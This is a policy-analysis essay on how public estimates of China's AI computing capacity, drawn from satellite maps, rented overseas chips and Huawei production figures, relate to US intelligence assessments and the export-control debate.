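The largest part of ChinaTalk's count is advanced chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, so even a perfect map of China would miss it. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). At about 2.5 H100e per chip, the contract provides about 37,500 H100e, more than Alibaba's Zhangbei campus. Such rentals are generally legal under US law.

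ChinaTalk's estimate of 1,026,000 H100e combines known projects with a multiplier for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty among the known projects is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to about 9 million H100e, and describes the low end as more likely if press reports are accurate. Replacing ChinaTalk's figure with 670,000 would lower China's total to about 2.5 million.

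Chinese companies seem able to use this compute for large-scale training, though ChinaTalk doubts it because of network delays. The chips in a training run mainly need fast connections to one another, and their distance from the engineers in China matters much less. The Carnegie Endowment also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers.

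Extending the map to Malaysia and Indonesia would show where the buildings are but not who uses them. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed 280,000 H100e at DayOne's Nusajaya site in Johor, Malaysia, and 84,000 at an Oracle site in Batam, Indonesia, but named no user for either. Together the two sites had more compute than the five Chinese sites did in November. Whether any of it belongs in China's total depends on rental contracts, which satellite images don't show.

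Naming the owner of the chips wouldn't show who uses them either, because cloud companies rent out some of their chips, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* points out. Customers sometimes rent through an intermediary, as Shenzhen University did when it used Nvidia chips on Amazon's cloud through Yunda Technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*. The university spent only about $28,000, but a larger customer could use the same arrangement. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves firms based in China, and none would say.

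## Does public analysis change official intelligence estimates?

There is no good public evidence that an outside estimate has changed an official estimate of China's computing capacity. This doesn't prove much, because the official estimates are classified and outsiders can't compare versions from before and after publication. The clearest lessons come from two older disputes about Chinese nuclear weapons. Outside analysts who found missile silos in 2021 were right, and officials said they already knew. A 2011 study of Chinese tunnels was probably wrong by a factor of more than ten, but Congress still ordered an official report on the subject.

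### Four possible effects

Public work could give the agencies a fact they lacked, or lead them to point their satellites and informants at something new. It could persuade them that one of their judgments is wrong. Or it could change nobody's mind and simply let officials discuss openly what they already knew. Each effect needs different evidence:

| Possible effect | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
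| Supplies a new fact | Proof that the agency lacked the fact before publication and used it afterward |
| Directs secret collection | A collection order, or an official's account of one, prompted by the publication |
| Challenges a judgment | The official estimates from before and after, and the reason for the change |
| Lets officials speak openly | An official who confirms after publication what the government had kept quiet |

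Public analysis can change an official estimate without leaving a public trace. An agency that learned of a Chinese data center from Epoch AI would have no reason to announce it, and some reason not to, because the admission would reveal what its own satellites had missed. Officials also have a motive to claim that they already knew. Without documents, neither their silence nor their claims of prior knowledge are strong evidence of whether public analysis changed an estimate.

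Officials sometimes support a sensitive claim with evidence from outside their own secret systems. In its August 2026 report, the Senate Intelligence Committee accused China of conducting nuclear tests with an explosive yield at its Lop Nur site, and said a seismic station in Kazakhstan had detected one on June 22, 2020. The station belongs to an international monitoring network, so the committee could mention it without exposing an American source. A public map of data centers could serve the same purpose. An official could discuss Huawei's Horinger campus by citing Epoch AI's images, without revealing what secret satellites had recorded there.

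### How does outside work reach the agencies?

The most formal route for outside authors' imagery analysis is NGA's Tearline program. According to NGA's *2025 Yearbook* (2025), an editorial board drawn from NGA and the armed services reviews every article, but NGA does not endorse the conclusions or guarantee their accuracy. A Tearline article is therefore not an official estimate, even though it appears on a military website.

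None of the nine articles that Tearline published in 2025 was about data centers. They covered subjects such as Chinese-owned mines in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Russia's Arctic gas plants and Syria's electrical grid. These subjects are weak evidence of what interests NGA, because authors propose their own topics.

NGA gives Tearline authors unclassified feedback on how it and other intelligence agencies used their work. If authors published that feedback, outsiders could see whether an article had influenced the agencies by supplying a new fact or had only been a convenient citation.

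Public work on data centers mostly lacks the kind of accuracy test found in one of the 2025 articles. Jack Johnson of Middlebury College wrote a program to count large ships near the North Korean port of Nampo in free radar images. He ran it on 494 images, then counted the ships by hand in a random sample of 52. The program was off by an average of 0.81 ships per image, and it matched the hand count exactly in 42% of the sample. Epoch AI could check its cooling model against a known capacity at only two places. A similar test on dozens of American data centers with public permits would probably help an official analyst more than another map, because the analyst would then know how far to trust the method in China.

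The agencies also have their own open-source offices, such as the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, which collects and translates foreign media. Their staff can read a Chinese city's announcement of a new data center as easily as Strider's can. Outsiders are more likely to add something when they have spent longer on the subject or know the industry better than agency staff.

The size of this official effort is hard to judge. The House's intelligence bill for 2027 would require the Director of National Intelligence to tell Congress how much each agency spends on open-source intelligence and how many people work on it, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). Congress probably doesn't already have those numbers in a usable form.

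Outside analysts can also share their findings privately. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis learned of a scheme to get high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, past export controls. Companies were shipping the memory to China attached to chips that didn't work, presumably so that buyers could remove it. SemiAnalysis disclosed the scheme privately in late January and wrote about it publicly later. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis article, claimed that the disclosure had probably ended the scheme, citing the return of the companies' revenue to normal.

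This may be the best example of outsiders supplying a new fact about Chinese compute, but the evidence is thin. The article doesn't name whoever received the private warning, and no official account shows that the government was unaware of the scheme. The revenue could also have fallen because the smugglers had switched to another supplier. Patel and colleagues partly concede this when they warn that other sources may remain.

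### What has Congress told the agencies to do?

None of the section headings for the 2026 intelligence provisions in the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) mentions commercial imagery or open-source intelligence. But a U.S. Congress report on the House's version lists a section on expanding purchases of commercial imagery and a whole title on open-source intelligence. Federal News Network reported that the open-source reforms did not make it into the final law.

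The House also wanted to restore money that the White House had cut from the NRO's purchases of commercial images, according to Breaking Defense's *House intel committee props up FY26 funding for NRO commercial imagery buys* (2025). The NRO reportedly spends about $400 million a year on commercial imagery and related studies.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* says a classified annex sets out the details of spending and policy. It also orders the agencies to follow the directions in both committees' reports, so some of what the House wanted on imagery could have survived without becoming sections of the law.

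On Chinese AI, the law requires the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek's app from their national security systems, with exceptions for research and national security. It creates a "mission manager" to oversee intelligence collection on China. It also gives the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write a strategy for collecting intelligence on emerging technologies and sharing it with other departments, including those that handle export controls. The last provision is probably the most relevant to compute, since the Commerce Department, which administers export controls, depends on other agencies for much of its intelligence.

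The law requires more on biotechnology: a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most formal joint judgment, of China's progress. The Director may add other sectors that seem related, but the public text does not require an estimate of Chinese AI or compute. One may well exist anyway, since the agencies can write estimates without a legal requirement.

A Senate proposal would have given outside analysts a regular official report to compare with their own work. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes a "China Economics and Intelligence Cell", run by the intelligence offices of the State and Treasury departments, that would have published an annual report on China's economic and technological development. The intelligence act that Congress passed does not create the cell.

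The House bill for 2027 contains another provision on open sources. It would have the agencies integrate open-source intelligence into collection management, the process by which they decide what to collect and how, according to the House Intelligence Committee (2026). In principle, an official who found a good public image of a Chinese campus could then point a secret satellite at something else. Public work would be more likely to guide secret collection as a result, although the provision seems to be mainly about the agencies' own open-source work.

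The same bill could also reduce the amount of public evidence. It would enforce restrictions on satellite companies with government contracts to stop them from releasing sensitive images that could harm national security. It is unclear from the committee's summary whether an image of a Chinese data center could fall under these restrictions.

The Senate committee has long worried that the government spends too little on commercial imagery, and that what the NRO buys doesn't match what NGA needs. For 2027, it wants the two agencies to report every quarter on how they are fixing this.

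Another Senate provision could make formal collaboration with think tanks harder. It would stop the agencies from using one central account to support joint analysis with nonprofit groups that take money from foreign governments, except those of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) authorizes $568 million for that account, plus a classified amount. The previous year's version of the provision, which did not become law, would also have covered federally funded research centers. Either version would probably affect briefings, workshops and joint projects, since intelligence analysts could still read think tanks' websites.

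The intelligence report that the committee proposes before each AI export license would be the closest thing to a published official estimate. It would have to cover the buyer's likely military uses of the technology and explain how the agencies would check that the buyer obeyed the license. Its main text would be unclassified, but the report would go to the president and the intelligence committees, and the committee's description does not require anyone to publish it.

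### What does a citation prove?

One practical reason for congressional staff to cite public estimates is that they can print them. In April 2025, for example, the House panel on China published a report on DeepSeek that used SemiAnalysis's figure of about 60,000 Nvidia chips. The report shows that lawmakers found a private estimate useful, but not what number the CIA had at the time or whether anyone there changed it.

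A missing citation also proves little about whether outside analysis had any influence. In its passage on AI exports, the Senate committee argues that one bad license could weaken American military advantages for years, and it cites no outside study. Elsewhere in the report, it cites documents from Congress's auditors by number. Think tanks may have shaped the passage on exports through briefings or conversations with staff, but readers have no way to tell.

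Congress may prefer an official baseline for an official report. The 2026 act orders a public report on the wealth of China's leaders and requires it to start from the proxies and associates named in a report the ODNI published in March 2025. Compute seems to have no comparable official baseline. The Senate's proposed China AI Power Report Act would create one and give outsiders their first real chance to see how far their estimates differ from the government's.

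### How many chips could Huawei make?

In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year. This gave outsiders a rare official figure to compare with their own. In September, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000, four times as many, including 653,000 of the more advanced 910C model. They called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark".

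Part of the gap could come from what each side counted. The private estimate includes chips built from dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million of these in violation of export controls, according to Patel and colleagues. A 910C contains two dies and the older 910B contains one. If all the other chips in the 2025 estimate were 910Bs, Huawei needed:

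$$2 \times 653{,}000 + 152{,}000 \approx 1.46 \text{ million dies}$$

SemiAnalysis also estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs. Those chips would have needed at most about 760,000 dies, bringing the total for both years to about 2.2 million. If no dies were lost in assembly, Huawei could have built all of the chips from its stockpile of Taiwanese dies. So if Kessler meant only chips made entirely in China, his number and SemiAnalysis's might not conflict.

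That reading doesn't settle the dispute, because Patel and colleagues also expected SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to produce enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. They thought a shortage of high-bandwidth memory was holding Huawei back. By their estimate, a ceiling of 200,000 would be far too low even for Chinese-made dies alone.

Their claim that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the Taiwanese dies is also hard to reconcile with SMIC making enough dies for nearly 1.5 million chips in 2025 alone. Perhaps most of SMIC's production came late in the year, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

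Later estimates are much closer to SemiAnalysis's figure of 653,000 than to Kessler's. Cottier and Bye estimated that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and ChinaTalk's count implies about 650,000. None of these figures comes from Huawei's own sales records, and the later ones may not independently confirm SemiAnalysis's, because private analysts use one another's work and ChinaTalk's number is suspiciously close to SemiAnalysis's.

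The map of data centers can't settle the question either. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Horinger and VNET's Ulanqab campus will together hold about 267,000 Huawei 910C chips by late 2026, more than Kessler's ceiling for all of Huawei's production in 2025. But that total includes chips sold in 2026, and the map relies partly on Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales.

Kessler's number was probably too low as an estimate of the chips Huawei could put on the market, but American intelligence wasn't necessarily wrong. He was a policy official testifying in public, and a low number made the export controls he enforced look effective. The classified estimate may have been higher, or may have been a range that included 200,000.

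SemiAnalysis had its own reasons to emphasize the danger. It sells research on chip supply, and the September article argues for tighter controls on memory. Its forecast that Chinese-made memory would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026 may also be wrong. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue that year, which would be at least $40,000 per chip if Huawei sold no more than 300,000. That seems high for chips with roughly half to three-quarters of an H100's peak performance, so Huawei probably had more memory than SemiAnalysis expected.

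Even if Commerce later raised its estimate, it would be hard to credit the SemiAnalysis article. Officials could have learned the same things from customs records, TSMC or informants. To show that the article caused the change, someone would have to publish the internal estimates and the reasons for revising them.

### The missile silos of 2021

In June 2021 Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth of the Middlebury Institute used commercial satellite images to find 119 apparent missile silos under construction near Yumen, in the deserts of northwestern China. A month later Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported a second field near Hami, in Xinjiang. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for America's nuclear forces, responded on Twitter that "the public has discovered what we have been saying all along".

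Strategic Command was claiming that the analysts had told it nothing new. The Pentagon's 2020 report on China's armed forces gives this claim some support, since it put the Chinese arsenal in the low 200s and expected it to at least double within ten years. But a general warning about growth is much less specific than the locations of 119 silos. Strategic Command may have known about every silo and kept quiet, or it may have known less than its statement implied.

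The Pentagon's next report, in November 2021, raised the forecast sharply to at least 1,000 warheads by 2030 and openly discussed the new silo fields. Outsiders can't tell from this sequence whether the analysts changed the government's estimate or only made it easier to publish. The second explanation is more likely, because American satellites have searched for missile silos since the 1960s and these fields lay in open desert. The public work would still have been valuable, because it let lawmakers and allied governments look at the pictures themselves instead of relying on the Pentagon's word.

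The analysts had correctly identified the missile silos. The Pentagon later reported that China had loaded missiles into at least some of them.

The case applies only partly to data centers. Silos are easier to recognize, because the ones near Yumen stood in a regular grid, many of them under identical shelters, while a data center can look like a warehouse. Their capacity is also easier to estimate, because each silo normally holds at most one missile, while a data center's capacity depends heavily on the chips inside.

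In both cases, a structure can be empty. The images from 2021 could not show how many silos China would fill, and images of a data center rarely show how many of its racks hold working chips. The Pentagon eventually gave the public an answer about the missiles, but no official source has done so about the chips at any of the Chinese sites on Epoch AI's map.

The agencies probably also have a smaller head start on data centers than they had on missile silos. Tracking foreign missiles is one of the oldest jobs in American satellite intelligence, while large AI data centers have mattered for only a few years. Useful clues about data centers include chip sales, cooling specifications and rental contracts, which outside specialists may know better than many government analysts do. Public analysis therefore seems more likely to supply new facts about compute than about silos, although no documented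 case proves it.

Officials also have less to confirm about data centers than about China's silo fields. China hadn't announced the silos, whereas Chinese companies and cities hold ceremonies for their data centers. Officials can mention a campus that Huawei advertises without relying on Epoch AI's analysis. They would gain more from public evidence of things that owners hide, such as smuggled chips or a military customer, but satellite images don't show either well.

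### The tunnels of 2011

Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official teaching at Georgetown University, spent three years with his students studying the tunnels in which China hides its nuclear missiles. Their work included translating Chinese documents and examining satellite images. Chinese media had reported about 5,000 kilometers of tunnels. In 2011 the study suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, when most estimates were in the low hundreds.

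The study circulated among senior defense officials before its publication, according to press reports at the time. Congress also took it seriously, and in the defense act for 2013 it ordered the head of Strategic Command to report on the tunnels and on America's ability to neutralize them. This is unusually good evidence that public analysis can affect what officials spend their time on. The study may also have led to new secret collection, since someone had to gather material for the report, but that is an inference.

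The 2011 estimate of 3,000 Chinese warheads apparently did not change the official count. In 2020, the Pentagon still put the arsenal in the low 200s. Even after a rapid expansion, its 2024 report gave a figure of just over 600. If those numbers are roughly right, the 2011 estimate was more than ten times too high.

Other specialists had found the weaknesses almost at once. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists traced the Chinese sources for the figure of 3,000 back to a single internet post from 1995, which others had copied. Critics also pointed out that China was thought to have produced only enough plutonium for several hundred warheads, regardless of how many its tunnels could hide.

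Data centers are a close analogy, because buildings and megawatts show how much computing China could house and power, but the supply of chips limits how much it can install. Strider and SCSP's total includes capacity that was only planned, so it has some of the tunnel study's weakness, but the error is much smaller and the two organizations disclose it.

Analysts of compute can at least make the equivalent of the plutonium check. Z.ai's reported one-gigawatt data center, for example, would hold about 480,000 H100 equivalents at Horinger's efficiency. If the chips were all 910Cs, the site would need:

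$$\frac{480{,}000}{0.76} \approx 630{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

That is about 70% of the 910Cs that Cottier and Bye estimate Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. One company is unlikely to have obtained so many, so either the site is still mostly empty, as the report that only part of it is running suggests, or it relies heavily on newer chips or chips from other manufacturers. An official who had only a satellite photograph of the building could make the same mistake as the Georgetown study, and a public chip count would be an easy way to catch it.

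## How do public estimates affect the policy debate?

Both sides of the export-control debate cite public estimates of Chinese compute, but there is little sign that these estimates have decided it. Washington froze sales of Nvidia's H20 in 2025 and then allowed them again, approved the much stronger H200 that December, and restricted Chinese use of rented chips in November 2026. Lobbying and a spy scandal seem to explain the timing of those decisions better than any new estimate. Estimates matter more in arguments about what a decision will achieve, and opposing sides often cite the same ones.

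### What moved the decisions?

In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for H20 sales, which froze Chinese orders. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump in person and warned that the company would lose $5.5 billion. In July Nvidia announced that sales would resume. Around the same time, Huang claimed that "China is right behind us."

*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) used public data to dispute this. Blablová and Rahman found that Chinese developers had trained more than 90% of 130 language models on Western hardware. They also cited estimates that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. But their article appeared on July 26, after Nvidia's announcement, so it could not have influenced the decision.

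A belief about Chinese compute influenced the H200 decision. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire wrote that the administration acted partly because it feared Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia. He argued from published chip specifications and production estimates that this fear was mistaken, because even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, it would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia.

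*Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the approvals covered roughly 880,000 H100 equivalents, nearly half the computing capacity that ChinaTalk had estimated was inside China.

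Policy tightened after the press reported in November 2026 that Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspected of spying for China. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China, and Huang stepped down but got his job back within weeks. Congressional leaders who had accepted looser rules began to talk about limits. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that lawmakers were pushing at least four chip-export bills, including one to give Congress more power over sales and one to make companies track their chips.

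On November 16 Commerce also issued a rule on rented compute. Suppliers now need a license to send chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. In April, ChinaTalk had published its estimate that Chinese users rented the equivalent of a million H100s abroad. The estimate clearly wasn't enough to produce a rule by itself, but it may have helped, because ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* says policy experts had been demanding one for a year.

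### One estimate, opposite policies

Huawei's Horinger campus has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2. A supporter of export controls can cite that as a success, and an opponent can cite it as proof that China is too far behind to worry about. A much larger Chinese site would cause the same trouble. Each conclusion needs a further premise, which the estimate doesn't supply:

| Estimate | Conclusion | What else must be true |
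|---|---|---|
| China has little compute | Controls work, so keep them | The controls caused the shortage |
| China has little compute | China is no threat, so sales are safe | The chips sold would not close the gap |
| China has a lot of compute | Controls are failing, so tighten them | The government could enforce tighter rules |
| China has a lot of compute | Controls are futile, so sell | Sales would hold back China's own chipmakers |

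McGuire calls Huawei's weak output "evidence that the controls are working". Epoch AI provides good support for this view. It estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100 chips and Nvidia the equivalent of 23 million, which puts Huawei's output below 4% of Nvidia's, or at 6% at the extremes of the estimates. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has restricted since December 2024.

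The premise is weaker for China's total stock of chips, because Beijing also keeps American chips out. About 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to press reports relayed by The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Those chips would add about a third to ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute inside China, so a low chip count partly reflects China's own policy. McGuire thought China's earlier refusal to import H20s was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, but by November Beijing was forgoing so much compute that this explanation had become less convincing.

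Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent comes closest to arguing that sales are safe. Asked about older Nvidia chips on November 20, he said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", although the Associated Press does not report him citing any estimate of Chinese compute. But the less compute China has, the more any sale adds. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would also exceed ChinaTalk's April estimate of all the compute China owned or rented.

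McGuire's scenario was far too high. Commerce approved less than a third of that number, and China received fewer still. The approved chips are also small relative to American supply, at about 4% of Nvidia's estimated output for 2026. Someone who cares mainly about the size of the American lead could reasonably call such sales safe, but someone who cares about what Chinese developers can do with another 880,000 H100e could not.

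ChinaTalk's April article made the clearest case that controls are failing. It argued that renting chips abroad made the controls on those chips "impotent", and called for know-your-customer rules requiring cloud companies to find out who their clients are. It also used the wide range of its own estimate as an argument, since a government that doesn't know how much compute China has can't tell whether its controls work. This is a fair point, but it means almost any result would have supported the proposal.

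Opponents reply that smuggling shows only that controls leak, not "that tighter ones will hold", as The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* puts it. ChinaTalk partly concedes this in its November model. Each additional 10% of rented compute that the new rule stops would set China back by a little more than a month by the end of 2028, so the six months in the article's title would require stopping roughly half of that compute. Uncertainty about how much the rule would stop accounts for about half the spread in the model's results.

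Huang now argues that controls are counterproductive. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said in remarks prepared for a House interview on December 1, according to International Business Times UK's *We Cannot Make the Same Mistake*. He warned that restrictions give Huawei a protected home market where it can develop its products before competing abroad.

Huang's argument seems wrong in the short run, because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand. Losing some customers to Nvidia would shorten its waiting list without reducing its output. His argument is stronger over a longer period, because developers who learn to use Huawei's chips may stay with them. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on Huawei chips, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. But Beijing was holding up H200 imports even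 while Washington allowed the sales, so Huawei would have had much of its protected market anyway.

### Compared with what?

The choice of comparison can make China look weak or strong. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, but ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips abroad, about as much compute as Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, was using at the end of 2025. Both figures could be right. The comparison with Nvidia helps in judging whether Huawei could supply the world, while the one with Anthropic is more useful for judging whether China could train a leading model. However, several Chinese companies share the rented chips.

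ChinaTalk estimated in April that rented chips supplied more than a third of China's compute, but in November it put the share at about a fifth. The amount rented rose only slightly, from 1.03 million to about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, so the November share implies a total of around six million, more than twice the April total. Some of that increase must be real growth, but ChinaTalk also built a new model, so the two totals aren't really comparable.

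A smaller rented share of compute makes the rule on rented compute look less important. ChinaTalk also gives the rented share of clusters with more than 2,000 chips, which is about a third. This measure makes sense if the aim is to slow the training of advanced models, which requires big clusters. It also makes the rule look more powerful, and ChinaTalk supports the rule, but it gives both shares and calls the numbers illustrative.

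ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's map of sites to calculate that data centers in Johor and Batam with likely Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100e between January and October. If so, the April estimate of a million rented H100e was probably too high at the time, because the total had reached only about 1.2 million by November. An overestimate could have gone uncorrected for months while people used it to argue for the rule.

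Forecasts make the dispute harder to settle. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, under looser and tighter controls:

| | US lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter controls | 17 times | 5 times |

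Tighter controls increase the American lead whether Chinese production is slow or fast. But the lead is the same with loose controls and slow Chinese production as with tight controls and fast Chinese production, so a forecaster's guess about Chinese factories affects the projected lead about as much as the policy does. If tighter controls also pushed China to build factories faster, as Huang believes, most of the benefit could disappear.

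A more accurate chip count wouldn't settle the basic disagreement, which Rhodium Group thinks is about AI that can build its own successors without human help. If the first country to develop such AI would gain a decisive advantage, even a temporary lead in compute would be very valuable. If its effects would come gradually, the case for selling chips to China and keeping it dependent on them is stronger.

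### Do satellite pictures change minds?

The best experimental evidence is about public opinion and does not involve AI. In *Private Eyes in the Sky*, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021) ran survey experiments, giving different groups different information and comparing their answers. They found that commercial satellite images can change support for leaders and their foreign policies. Depending on what they showed, the images strengthened or weakened the effect of similar information from the government.

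Soon after the discovery of China's missile silos, two political scientists argued in Good Authority that public satellite images leave leaders less freedom. The images can contradict a leader's claims and create pressure for or against a confrontation. They speculated that the American government may have kept quiet about the silos partly to avoid such pressure, as well as to protect its sources.

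Judging by the experiments, voters would probably trust an official statement about a Chinese data center less if a public image contradicted it. But few voters follow chip licensing, and the experiments measured public opinion, not the behavior of the legislators and officials who decide licensing policy. People in government also have other sources of information, so a public image may affect them less.

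The experiments also tested images, while the export-control debate mostly uses numbers. Unlike a photograph of a missile silo, which shows the thing in dispute, a photograph of a data center doesn't show the chips that the accompanying number refers to. The Federation of American Scientists points out that news organizations like satellite images as a "flashy and attractive visual". A sharp picture may make readers too confident in the number, though the experiments didn't test this.

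### From estimate to headline

News coverage caused problems for researchers who used satellite images before anyone used such images to count AI chips. In *Who's deceiving whom?*, Pollack warned that New York Times coverage of a think tank's report on North Korea put the credibility of open-source research at risk. According to an excerpt in InDepthNews, Pollack also wrote that small nonprofit groups, with few trained analysts and unreliable funding, had concentrated on a handful of targets and given North Korea an unusually large share of their attention.

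Research on compute also favors sites that analysts can photograph. The Federation of American Scientists limited its work mainly to data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings. ChinaTalk reports that three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at locations linked to Chinese tenants. That figure is not Johor's share of all Chinese renting abroad, because it would omit a Chinese company renting part of an ordinary cloud data center in Virginia. ChinaTalk says the new rule doesn't yet cover such a company either.

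Headline writers also tend to describe planned capacity as if it were running. Tom's Hardware wrote in a headline that Z.ai "powers up" a one-gigawatt data center, but reported in the article that only part of the site was on. Commerce approved nearly 880,000 chips for export to China, but Nvidia described its actual shipments as "limited", and hundreds of thousands of H200s had apparently got no further than Hong Kong. A reader who saw only the number approved could easily assume that China had all of those chips.

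Ranges and limits often disappear when one analyst cites another. Kessler gave Congress an upper limit of 200,000 Huawei chips, but McGuire cited this in an article as a forecast that China as a whole would make 200,000 AI chips.

McGuire also credited SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished Huawei chips for 2025. SemiAnalysis's September article had estimated 805,000, and gave a figure like McGuire's only for 2026 chips with Chinese-made memory. McGuire may have been using a different SemiAnalysis estimate, but he also called 800,000 chips double the highest public estimate, when SemiAnalysis had already published one that high. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about 800,000.

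The mistake hardly affected McGuire's main conclusion, because Nvidia is so far ahead that doubling Huawei's output barely changes the comparison. It would matter much more for estimating how many large clusters Huawei could supply.

ChinaTalk also dropped the range from its estimate of rented compute. In April it estimated 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e, which would be 25% to 50% of the total if its central estimate for chips inside China was right. By November it described the rented share as "more than a third".

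### Who benefits from a large or small number?

Nvidia has the most obvious financial interest in the debate. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed that China was very close to the United States in AI, which supported his case for selling China more chips. Satellite companies also benefit when their pictures seem revealing. Maxar's *Revealing intent* used research by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, on North Korean missiles to market the company's images.

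Research firms benefit when journalists treat them as authorities. The Hindustan Times article quotes Daniel Nishball, SemiAnalysis's director of research, who said the November rule would "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access". The quotation also advertises the data SemiAnalysis sells. ChinaTalk's warnings about loopholes suggest the forecast may be too confident.

A financial interest doesn't make an estimate wrong. SemiAnalysis's figure for Huawei's 2025 output seems to have been much more accurate than Kessler's. Nonprofit work also has sponsors. The Federation of American Scientists disclosed in its report that the work was funded by a fellowship from GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy. That disclosure lets readers look for bias, though nothing in the report's cautious conclusions suggests that the money affected them.

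Some numbers have no identifiable analyst behind them at all. gentic.news' *Satellite Data Reveals 37 New AI Data Center Sites Under Construction Globally*, which a machine wrote, credits the Federation of American Scientists with finding 37 sites, six of them in China, with a total capacity of more than 48 gigawatts. The federation's report on data-center imagery is a study of two sites, Ajman and Memphis. It may have published a global count elsewhere, but these figures can't be right in any case. The item says that the largest site has 1.2 gigawatts, so 37 sites could have at most:

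$$37 \times 1.2 = 44.4 \text{ gigawatts}$$

The item also includes a claim that someone had checked its facts. A busy congressional aide could easily copy the number of Chinese sites and attribute it to a respected organization.

### Checking official claims

These distortions have to be weighed against the alternative of relying on governments and companies to describe their own performance. In an article for NK News, Pollack argued that the 2003 invasion of Iraq had made an independent check on official weapons claims more urgent than ever. Officials control the secret analysis and decide which parts to publish. Outside research gives legislators something to compare with what officials show them.

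One such check took place in 2018, after an intelligence source told the Washington Post that North Korea was still making missiles. The reporter asked Jeffrey Lewis, whose team later found the Yumen silos, for independent confirmation. The team identified the factory and looked through old commercial images of it. The images showed trucks coming and going, including bright red trailers of a kind North Korea had used to carry long-range missiles, according to the Pulitzer Center. The Post could then publish with evidence beyond one anonymous source.

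Legislators can use public compute estimates in much the same way. On December 3, 2026, Huang told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A senator who had read ChinaTalk's or Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips would know that the total was too large to dismiss as a few servers. Neither estimate relied much on satellite images.

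Companies and foreign governments can use the same material. The November rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American buyers. A Malaysian official who doubted Washington's account of Johor could look up the sites in Epoch AI's database and examine the assumptions behind the estimates. There is no documented case of a government using the data to challenge the rule, but it would be easy to do, and much harder if the only estimates were classified.

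Outsiders can't check every claim that matters to the rule. The rule exempts data centers whose Chinese customers use them only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which video to show next. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. If ByteDance said it used the chips only to rank videos, satellite images would show the size of the buildings but not whether the claim was true.

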